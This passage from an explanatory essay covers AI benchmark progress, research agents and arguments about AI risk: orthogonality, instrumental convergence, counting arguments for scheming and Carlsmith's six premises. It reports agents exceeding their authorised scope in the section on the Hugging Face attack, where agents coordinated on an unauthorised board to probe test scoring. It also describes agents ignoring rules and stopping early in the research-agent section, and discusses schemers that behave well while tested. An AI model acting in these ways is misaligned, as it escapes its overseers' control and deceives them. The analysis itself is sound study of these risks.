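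This method helps both small and large models. The winners of the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 with a model of only 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which they trained further during the test. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists two higher commercial scores from that period. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 reached 37.6 per cent at $2.20 a puzzle, and Poetiq's refinement system, built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, reached 54 per cent at $30 a puzzle.

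A less flattering explanation is practice. Developers can have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, little in the test is new to the model. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's number code for colours, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the instructions mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test. Part of the rise on ARC-AGI-2 may therefore reflect familiarity with the format, a problem similar to but milder than the contamination that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

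ARC-AGI-3's designers kept the private games unlike the public ones, so this kind of practice is less useful. At first, models had trouble even with what they could see. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. The models could often tell what a single action had changed but failed to find the general rule, or they mistook the game for a different one. Astra, by contrast, kept compact notes in its own shorthand, recording the positions of objects, the rules found so far and the next moves.

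The harness also affects scores. Astra's score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent when ARC Prize used a harness that preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The model was the same, so the gain didn't come from a larger model. OpenAI had already found that these two features tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet thinks general settings available to every customer are fair, but harnesses made for the benchmark are not.

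TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that same harness, which is still a very large gain in about two months.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and much of the world has neither.

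### AI agents as researchers

*ARC-AGI-3* proposes that reasoning models can automate a domain if the base model knows enough about it and there is an exact way to check answers. Programming often meets both conditions, but scientific research often fails the second because no automatic test shows whether a question was worth asking or an experiment was convincing.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's usual data. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use and further money for GPUs. The researchers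 who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed eleven collaborators beforehand, and nine wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The research was poor. The two papers received a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data from a model's internal workings, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such method would. One of the original authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

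Both agents could consult AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. But the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When one experiment was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol, the result was similar, although that agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

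Three runs are a small sample. Agents that could write an acceptable paper 30 per cent of the time would still fail three independent attempts in a row about 34 per cent of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). The same errors of judgment appear in the logs of every run, which is better evidence than the count. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research.

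Some evidence points the other way. In 2025 a system called AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for blind review at a conference workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. But reviewing is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and publicise only the successes.

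Kirgis and colleagues raise the possibility of using AI reviewers to train better researchers, as automatic tests help train better programmers. This would require reviewers that can tell good papers from bad ones. Since both of the agents' papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) states that none of the three models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

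### Errors over long tasks

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. In his view, text leaves out most of what people and animals learn from the physical world, and predicting the next word is not the same as planning. He wants to build systems that learn an abstract model of the world and use it to predict the consequences of their actions.

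One of his arguments, from talks he gave in 2023, is about accumulating errors. Suppose each word a model produces has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course. If the errors are independent, the probability that an answer of n words stays correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is one in a thousand, a 1,000-word answer stays correct about 37 per cent of the time, and a 10,000-word answer less than once in 20,000.

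The weak point is the word "irretrievably", because a system that notices its mistakes can correct them. If each step of a task goes wrong 1 per cent of the time, a hundred steps all succeed about 37 per cent of the time. If a check repairs nine errors in ten, this rises to about 90 per cent. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a helper program invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught every one, though the researchers could not count errors that they missed themselves. LeCun's formula shows why long tasks require error correction, but not that language models are incapable of it.

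Current agents are still unreliable over long periods in other ways. Kirgis and colleagues limited the length of the papers, and both agents exceeded the limits, so NeurIPS would have rejected the papers without review. The agents also acknowledged rules about how long to explore and later ignored them. Kirgis and colleagues think part of the reason is that an agent's record of a project that lasts days becomes too long for the model to handle, so the software has to condense it and instructions get lost. Condensing helped Astra with ARC-AGI-3, but a game there involves far less to remember.

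Agents are also bad at judging when to stop. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper. On another test, in which agents train small language models, a person had to prompt the GPT-5.5 agent to continue each time it stopped early, according to a note in the published results. Kirgis and colleagues also had to intervene, fixing a fault in the harness, extending the deadline by a day and asking for rewrites because the papers were so hard to read.

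### The dispute over scaling

Many AI researchers share at least part of LeCun's doubt. AAAI (2025), the main American association of AI researchers, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. About two-thirds were in universities, and a fifth were students. Of those who answered about AGI, 76 per cent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* summarises the weaknesses the report identifies, including those in long-term planning, continual learning and memory for particular events.

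The survey has limits as evidence. Respondents chose their topics, and only 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 per cent those on robots and other embodied systems. Work on the report also ended in spring 2025, before nearly all of the progress on ARC-AGI-2.

The question is also ambiguous, because "current approaches" might mean only training ever larger models on more text, or might also include reasoning at length, refinement loops and other methods developers were already trying. The ARC results support the majority on the first reading, since scaling base models by a factor of 10,000 achieved little on those puzzles, but count against it on the second, at least for abstract puzzles. The scores are consistent both with supporters' claim that language models learned to reason and with sceptics' claim that developers had to add something new.

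Some reports of the survey overstated its results. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* replaces "current AI approaches" with large language models and "unlikely" with "dead end". Someone who thinks scaling is unlikely to produce AGI may still expect another method to do so. For instance, 62 per cent of those who answered the survey's questions on reasoning thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system with human-level reasoning. The AAAI report's chapter on embodied AI also finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to building embodied agents that match or exceed human performance.

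## Agents that combine high intelligence with any goal

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a partial answer to the question of what a machine far more intelligent than people would try to do. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. His examples include an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and one whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

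People use the thesis to support three different claims:

- Superintelligent agents with almost any goal are logically possible.
- Such agents are also nomologically possible.
- Training by current methods would give AI systems goals from all over this range, so developers could easily end up with a harmful one.

The claim about training concerns what will probably happen, so an argument about possibility can't establish it. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis concerns logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligent agent a particular goal might still be hard in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses other writers of defending the modest claim about possibility and then relying on a much stronger one about the AI that people are likely to build. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds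 It, Everyone Dies*, goes from what a superintelligence "could in principle" pursue to what current methods can produce "in practice". The supplement marks this change openly, but its claim about practice still needs separate evidence.

### Describing such an agent

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. This definition doesn't restrict what the plans are for, so it is compatible with a goal like making paperclips.

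One objection is that a very intelligent agent would discover what is morally right, and that this knowledge would move it to act. David Hume denied that beliefs alone can motivate anyone. If Hume was right, the objection fails. Bostrom argues that it fails even if some beliefs do motivate, because an agent could have other desires strong enough to override them, or could be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning, for instance at moving all his dental appointments to Tuesdays.

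The thesis has exceptions, and Armstrong (2013) says in *General Purpose Intelligence* that it is false if "taken literally". An agent that wants above all to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. An agent also can't function if its goal is so complicated that writing it down would take the material of five planets. Armstrong therefore restricts the thesis to goals of manageable complexity that don't refer to the agent's own intelligence. Impossible goals are not an exception, since an agent can pursue something it can't achieve, as many people have done in trying to trisect an arbitrary angle with a compass and straightedge.

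### Whether such agents could exist

Armstrong also argues that such agents could exist in the actual universe. He begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that maximises whatever reward signal it is given. No computer can run AIXI, so the model shows only that the description of such an agent is coherent. But suppose something with AIXI's abilities tried to design a machine that could operate in our world and pursue some goal G. If it succeeded, such a machine could exist.

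If no efficient machine could have goal G, then no designer, however capable, could build one. Armstrong argues that denying the orthogonality thesis therefore has very implausible consequences. A society that badly wanted a machine with goal G would have to fail to design one, even with a million years and huge resources. The society couldn't effectively pursue G itself either, because it can be regarded as an agent with that goal. Armstrong admits that these consequences all follow from the claim that no efficient machine could have goal G, so they illustrate how strong that claim is but don't add separate evidence against it.

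His argument from oracles is more direct. An oracle is a machine that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. One could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI would ask the oracle what each available action would lead to, then choose the one that best achieves G. The combined system would pursue G with superhuman foresight. Any superintelligent agent has to predict the results of its own actions, so someone who rejects the argument has to explain why this ability can serve only certain goals.

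The oracle doesn't have to predict everything perfectly, since no machine inside the universe can guarantee perfect prediction. But the human-level AI has to think of good plans to ask about, and the oracle must not have goals that would make it mislead the AI. Some such combinations might therefore fail, but that doesn't suggest that some goals are incompatible with intelligence. Armstrong quotes an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

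If the laws of nature allow superintelligent agents at all, they very probably allow ones with a wide range of goals. For agents that people could build, Armstrong defends a weaker conclusion, that high intelligence constrains an agent's goals very little. He doesn't claim to have proved the full thesis for them.

### Two senses of intelligence

A common argument that AI is dangerous has two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that both premises are true but that "intelligence" means something different in each. An AI that escapes human control would need general intelligence, like a human's but greater. The second premise, known as the orthogonality thesis, is about instrumental intelligence, the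 ability to achieve whatever goal one has. General intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals, and an agent that reflects may give up a bad one.

Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved Go program. People who warn about AI expect such a program to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. To have these ideas, the program has to consider the world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not then also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

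Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that an agent can consider a thought without accepting it. A superintelligent agent could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and would conclude that it isn't. To decide whether another goal is better than its own, an agent needs a standard, and the standard it has is its current goal. A paperclip maximiser that considers protecting ecosystems instead will therefore compare how many paperclips each choice leads to, and will usually keep its goal.

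Häggström describes one case in which a paperclip maximiser would change its goal. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximiser and all the paperclips it can find, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. The maximiser agrees because changing its goal leads to more paperclips than keeping it.

Häggström concedes that his reply would fail if three disputed philosophical views were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent who knows them will act on them. A superintelligent agent might then be unable to have a stable desire for paperclips, which his argument assumes is possible. Even then, people might not be safe. If morality required as much pleasure as possible, the agent might replace humans with something that produces pleasure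 more efficiently. Häggström also mentions an intermediate possibility, suggested by Armstrong, in which agents revise their goals but end up with one of a limited number.

Müller and Cannon's evidence is that humans sometimes reflect on their goals and change them. To refute the thesis, they would need to show that every sufficiently intelligent agent gives up its harmful goals, and human history counts against this. Armstrong's list of scientists includes Ted Kaczynski, a gifted mathematician who killed people with letter bombs, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme. Both had general intelligence in Müller and Cannon's sense, so general intelligence and harmful goals have actually occurred together in humans. Nobody has an example of an agent far above the human level. But a superintelligent agent needn't excel at everything, so it could be poor at moral reasoning.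 It could also be good at moral reasoning and not care about the conclusions.

### Counting possible goals

If almost any goal is possible, one might argue that a trained AI system will probably have a bad goal, because there are many more bad goals than good ones. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the general pattern of this argument. Someone draws from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, so they will probably get an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

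Joseph Carlsmith's 2023 report "Scheming AIs" contains the best-known version. A schemer, in his sense, is an AI system that behaves well in training because this will help it gain power later. Carlsmith's strict counting argument runs as follows:

1. A system that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to get a high reward in training.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still get a high reward, because it behaves well as a means to that goal.
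3. So more of the possible systems that get a high reward are schemers.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

He prefers a "hazy" version, in which the premise is only that there seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer, and the conclusion is that the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something about training prevents it. He put the probability of scheming at roughly 25 per cent for goal-directed systems that are sophisticated enough to scheme and are trained by ordinary methods.

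The fourth step moves from a number of possibilities to a probability. A small example shows what this leaves out. Consider rules that take three inputs, each 0 or 1, and give an output of 0 or 1. There are eight combinations of inputs, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. Suppose a learner sees the correct output for the six combinations with one or two 1s, but not for the two in which the inputs are all 0 or all 1. Four rules fit everything it has seen:

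| Output 1 if... | No 1s (unseen) | One 1 | Two 1s | Three 1s (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least two inputs are 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| an even number are 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| exactly two are 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| any number but one are 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A learner that picks among the four rules at random has a one-in-four chance of getting both unseen cases right, but real learners don't pick at random. Suppose the correct rule is "at least two inputs are 1". Rosenblatt's simplest perceptron can represent only this one of the four rules, so once it fits the six examples, it will always get both unseen cases right. A learner that prefers rules about whether the number of 1s is odd or even would get both wrong. If the correct rule were "an even number of inputs are 1", the results would be reversed.

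The same arithmetic applies to goals. Suppose there are N bad goals for every good one, and training is w times as likely to produce the good goal as any particular bad one. The probability of a good goal is then

w / (w + N).

With N = 3, this is 25 per cent if w = 1, 90 per cent if w = 27, and about 3 per cent if w = 0.1. A larger N makes a good goal less likely, but the probability also depends on w, which in turn depends on the learner's inductive bias and the training data.

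### The attack on counting arguments

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, test this way of reasoning on a case with a known result. Ethan Caballero and colleagues trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 problems out of 100 million. There are 19,999 possible sums, so a function picked at random from all those that fit the 992 examples would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each unseen answer right. Its chance of getting even half of them right would be too small for ordinary mathematical software to compute. Yet networks trained on such problems learn to solve new ones.

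Some networks fit their training data but fail on other data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced such networks by rewarding a network for failing on examples outside the training set, and the results did no better than chance on fresh test data. Many of them have parameters close to those of networks that ordinary training finds, one of which got 98.5 per cent of the test data right. So developers can produce them on purpose, but ordinary training avoids them, however numerous they are.

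Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. Half the cubes have sides of no more than half a metre if all side lengths are equally likely, but only an eighth do if all volumes are equally likely. Goals are even harder to divide up. One can add to the list of bad goals by distinguishing paperclips of different sizes, and to the list of good ones by distinguishing ways to help people.

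Belrose and Pope also question whether a trained system has a distinct goal. Carlsmith describes a picture of an AI with a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever the slot contains. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce this design, because specialising in one task takes fewer resources than keeping the knowledge and skills for every possible goal. In their view, a goal is a convenient summary of how a system behaves, and developers can predict it from the behaviour in the training data.

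This doesn't affect Armstrong's argument, which only requires that someone could build a system with replaceable goals, but it does weaken the idea that training fills the goal slot at random. However, a system's behaviour in training may fit several descriptions of its goal. Belrose and Pope discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, and answer that evolution only has to make the frog behave well in situations it is likely to meet. That may be enough for a frog in a pond, but the difference between flies and dots matters if a black dot moves across a screen, and people want AI systems to behave well in situations that never arose in training.

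### Replies

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argues in the comments on the essay that Belrose and Pope should have counted the settings of a network's parameters rather than the functions it could compute, because many settings compute the same function, and a simple function has more settings that compute it than a complex one does.

For example, suppose a toy computer's programs are 20 bits long. If a rule takes 5 bits to state, the other 15 can be anything, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 programs follow that rule. If a rule takes 15 bits, only 2⁵ = 32 programs do. The procedure for addition is far shorter than a table of 100 million answers, so this kind of count can predict that networks will learn to add. So although Belrose and Pope's count fails, other counting arguments may still work.

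Another commenter applies this to goals, arguing that although "be helpful" may be a short specification, "pursue whatever happens to be stored here" is also short, and nearly everything that could be stored there is bad. Belrose and Pope doubt that this kind of reasoning applies to neural networks. They also think networks' known biases count against scheming. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically when it notices subtle signs that it could escape.

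A third participant asks what counting contributes once simplicity determines the weights. Counting still supplies N in the formula, but the disagreement is about w, and observations of trained systems are better evidence about w than any list of goals. In an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, an AI learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to go right rather than to collect the coin, which was an unintended goal but a simple one, closely related to the intended goal. When the researchers moved the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training games, the AI learned to collect it.

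Schemers would be harder to correct. Researchers know from tests on fresh examples that networks usually generalise, and a network that had only memorised its training data would fail such a test. A schemer would pass, because it would behave well whenever it thought someone was testing it. So the successes of neural networks are weaker evidence against scheming than against memorising.

*Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* builds a different argument on this point. It argues that a sufficiently capable system will maximise its reward in training whatever its final goal is, since poor performance would lead the developers to change it, so training can't favour one goal over another. Even if that's right, it doesn't follow that every goal is equally likely. Training could still shape the system's goals in an earlier period, when it was less capable, and those goals may influence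 later ones. The essay allows for such a period, though it expects further training to change where and how the system stores its goals.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their criticism of the strict argument is convincing, but refuting an argument for a high probability doesn't by itself justify such a low one. Justifying it would require good evidence about how training affects systems capable of scheming.

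### Randomly chosen desires

Bostrom's reason for concern about AI systems, even those with harmless goals, is the instrumental convergence thesis. It says that certain steps help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably take them. He lists staying in existence, keeping one's goals, improving oneself and acquiring resources. Most goals might be harmless in themselves, even if they were random, but an AI could still do harm in pursuing them. For example, an AI that only wanted to count grains of sand might try to take over a whole island and protect itself from anyone who could switch it off.

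Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* separates two claims in this thesis: that something would help an agent achieve its goals, and that the agent will pursue it. Stealing a million pounds would help most people with most of their plans, but few try, because they might go to prison or because they think stealing is wrong. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* draws a similar distinction and argues that the strength of both claims depends on which goals superintelligent agents are likely to have and how rational they are.

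Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to work out how rational agents would choose if their desires were random. He finds that they would tend to make choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve their desires and choices that give them more options later.

Agents with random desires tend to prefer options that leave them more choices later. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a choice of three, and the agent's desires give all four outcomes independent random values. The best outcome is behind the second door three times out of four, so the agent will usually choose that door.

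The preference for leaving less to chance can be weaker. Suppose an agent has three options: two certain outcomes and a coin toss between two others. The value of the coin toss is the average of two values, so it is extremely high less often than the value of a certain outcome. If the four outcomes' values are drawn independently from the same bell curve, the coin toss is the best option about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for an unbiased choice.

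Gallow finds no such tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes that these biases give at best weak support for expecting catastrophe. One could reply that money and computing power keep many choices open, so a preference for having more choices later might lead an agent to seek resources. How often this happens depends on the situations the agent faces. An agent that can already do everything it wants gains little from more options, and trying to seize power could leave a great deal to chance.

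### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a hacking test run by OpenAI, AI agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In an investigation published in August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to METR, the agents' main goal seemed to be to find out how the test's scoring worked.

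The attack proves that developers using present methods can produce agents that act together outside their authorised scope, even when nobody intends it. One can no longer argue that agents trained to be useful will always respect the limits of their task.

An agent finding out how its test is scored is much weaker evidence that training can produce any goal. Training rewards doing well on the test, and finding out how it is scored is closely related to doing well. The agent's goal is more like that of the AI that went right and missed the coin than like a random draw from all possible goals. An agent that spent the test trying to count grains of sand would have been better evidence for random goals.

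The attack also doesn't establish what the agents' final goals were, or whether they had any stable ones. An agent might have joined in because it cared only about its score, because it had learned to investigate every system it could reach, or because it was scheming and thought a high score would help it later. The attack fits all these motives, just as six examples fitted four rules, although the motives would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary the circumstances, for example by telling some agents exactly how the scoring works.

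The 700 attackers are not 700 independent tests of what training produces, because copies of one model share whatever tendencies training gave it, and agents that exchange messages can influence each other. Estimating how often training leads to such behaviour would require many separately trained models, including those that stayed within their limits.

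## Which grade of possibility arguments about AI risk need

A superintelligent agent with a harmful goal can't hurt anyone until somebody builds it and it gets a chance to act. So an argument that AI endangers humanity has to both show what is possible and predict what people and machines will do. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) splits one such argument into six premises and gives each a probability, so readers can check how much the result depends on claims about what is possible.

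### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have three properties:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: they make plans and carry them out in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: their models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

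An APS system need not be superintelligent, since it could be worse than people at most other tasks. Every premise has a deadline of 2070, and each probability assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems and can afford to | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
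| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment destroys humanity's long-term potential, which makes it an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first premise is a claim of technological possibility. It has a deadline and a rough budget, and it allows any method. Carlsmith doesn't argue for the 65 per cent in his report. He took it from his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on research at Open Philanthropy, and he invited readers with other forecasts to put in their own number. Suppose a reader puts in 100 per cent. The product is then

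0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.079.

If Carlsmith had been certain that the AI systems in question were possible, his estimate of the risk would have risen from about 5 to about 8 per cent. Most of his doubt was about how hard it is to build safe systems and how far failures would spread.

The fact that physics permits APS systems is not enough to justify the 100 per cent. If nobody can afford one before 2300, there will be none to deploy by 2070, and the other premises will have nothing to apply to.

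A proof of impossibility would make much more difference than a proof of possibility. If Landgrebe and Smith were right that no machine will reach human-level intelligence, and if this also ruled out APS systems, the first factor and therefore the product would be zero. Even then the risk might not be zero. Carlsmith describes his total as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. Systems that don't meet his definition of APS might also seek power.

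Carlsmith also cautions readers against relying too much on the exact numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. People also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, which can lower the result of a long argument considerably. Six premises at 90 per cent each give an overall probability of only 53 per cent. As a partial check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent.

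These figures date from April 2021, and in May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 per cent. More confidence in the first premise can't explain the whole increase, because even certainty about it would raise the total to only 7.9 per cent. He must also have assigned higher probabilities to the later premises, or to routes to catastrophe they don't cover.

Carlsmith was unsure of the second premise mainly because collections of specialised programs might do most work without planning or strategic awareness. Developers have since put enormous effort into general agents instead, and these can now run experiments for days. He also expected "warning shots", smaller failures that would give people time to respond before a trillion-dollar one. The attack on Hugging Face looks like a warning shot, since people discovered it while the damage was still small.

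### From what physics permits to what people build

Some people support claims like Carlsmith's first premise by appealing to physics. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does this to explain why companies might build a superintelligence. It argues that no law of physics keeps silicon minds less capable than biological ones, and that planes, nuclear weapons and rockets also seemed unattainable until people built them.

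All the examples on this list are successes. Physics also permits a staffed research station on Pluto, but nobody has built one. Estimating how often people manage to build what physics permits would require counting the failures and the things nobody has tried as well. A general principle could make that count unnecessary, and two philosophers of technology and physics have proposed one.

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes the Technological Completion Conjecture, which is that if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. By "possible" he means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. He thinks short-term choices affect only the order in which capabilities arrive. If nobody funds the direct route to a capability, progress elsewhere will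 eventually open an indirect route, or make the direct one so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

Bostrom points out two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be too hard to develop, however long people try, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though science continues.

Even if the conjecture is true, it gives no date, and it concerns capabilities rather than particular machines. Suppose the important capabilities are curing diseases, designing materials and running factories. If specialised programs eventually provide all of these, the conjecture will hold even if no one ever builds a superintelligent agent. For the conjecture to imply that someone will build one, some important capability must require such an agent, or having one must itself be an important basic capability.

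The qualification "important basic" is easy to lose. According to the edit history of *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia, an editor replaced Bostrom's wording with "all possible technological capabilities" that the laws of physics allow. This claim is much stronger, because physics presumably allows many useless machines, and science could flourish forever without anyone developing them.

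David Deutsch defends a principle that sounds even stronger. Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, proposes to express all of physics as statements about which transformations something can bring about, which it can't, and why. He calls a task possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it and keep its ability to do so again. He then argues as follows:

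1. Suppose that no law of nature forbids a task, but some obstacle stands in the way.
2. If the obstacle is a lack of knowledge or wealth, which Deutsch calls "parochial", it doesn't make the task impossible.
3. If the obstacle would remain whatever anyone learned, then the statement that it would remain is itself a law of nature.
4. That law would forbid the task, which contradicts the first step.

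So every task is either forbidden by a law of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. *Constructor theory of time* (2025) restates this conclusion as there being no third option between possible and impossible.

Deutsch's principle is a weak basis for forecasts because it covers what is achievable "with the right knowledge", and that knowledge may be infeasible to find. For example, opening a safe with a 40-digit code is achievable with the right knowledge. Someone who knows the code can open it in a minute, but someone who doesn't, and tries a billion codes a second, would need about 3 × 10²³ years to try them all. Likewise, Deutsch's principle is compatible with Kalai's conjecture that an efficient human-like program exists but would take astronomical resources to find.

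Deutsch adds that a task counts as possible only if some chain of steps, starting from what occurs in nature, could produce the machine that performs it. He calls the version of a task that includes these preparations "pharaonic", after the biblical pharaoh who made his slaves find their own materials for bricks. Whether people can carry out the pharaonic version depends partly on what is available where they live.

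The condition about knowledge still applies when the task description includes a deadline. *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, a set of reader's notes, quotes a version of the principle that covers tasks "to be performed in a given time with given resources". On that version, either the laws of nature rule out building an APS system by 2070 on a given budget, or a perfectly informed builder could do it. That settles technological possibility only for builders who already know everything they need, as with the aeroplane in 1900. *Constructor Theory of Probability* (2015) explicitly denies that a possible task must be performed, because people may never build a machine that can perform it.

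Deutsch's view of AI in 2012 shows how far apart the grades can be. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he wrote that AGI "must be possible", for the reason behind the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. He also wrote that the field had made no progress towards AGI in six decades, and that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. These claims were consistent, because the first was about what physics allows and the second was about whether anyone had a method. The claim about progress is now out of date, at least for anyone who measures progress by what machines can do.

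### What "within decades" means in forecasts

Since neither principle supplies a date, claims that AGI will arrive within decades depend on forecasts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports forecasts from a survey of its expert panel that April and May. Its demanding standard for AGI requires outperforming 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction.

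Once the condition "if that happens" is included, the experts' answers imply a chance of roughly 40 per cent by 2050, which is half of 80 per cent. This figure is approximate because one can't strictly multiply a group's medians. A newspaper that reported "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be leaving out the condition. The institute has also warned that, judging from recent benchmark results, its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

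Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, were much earlier. In July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters there put the "first general AI system" at October 2032. That question requires, among other things, a long adversarial Turing test and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from instructions. Neither definition is strictly easier to meet, because the institute's standard requires no robot but covers every office job.

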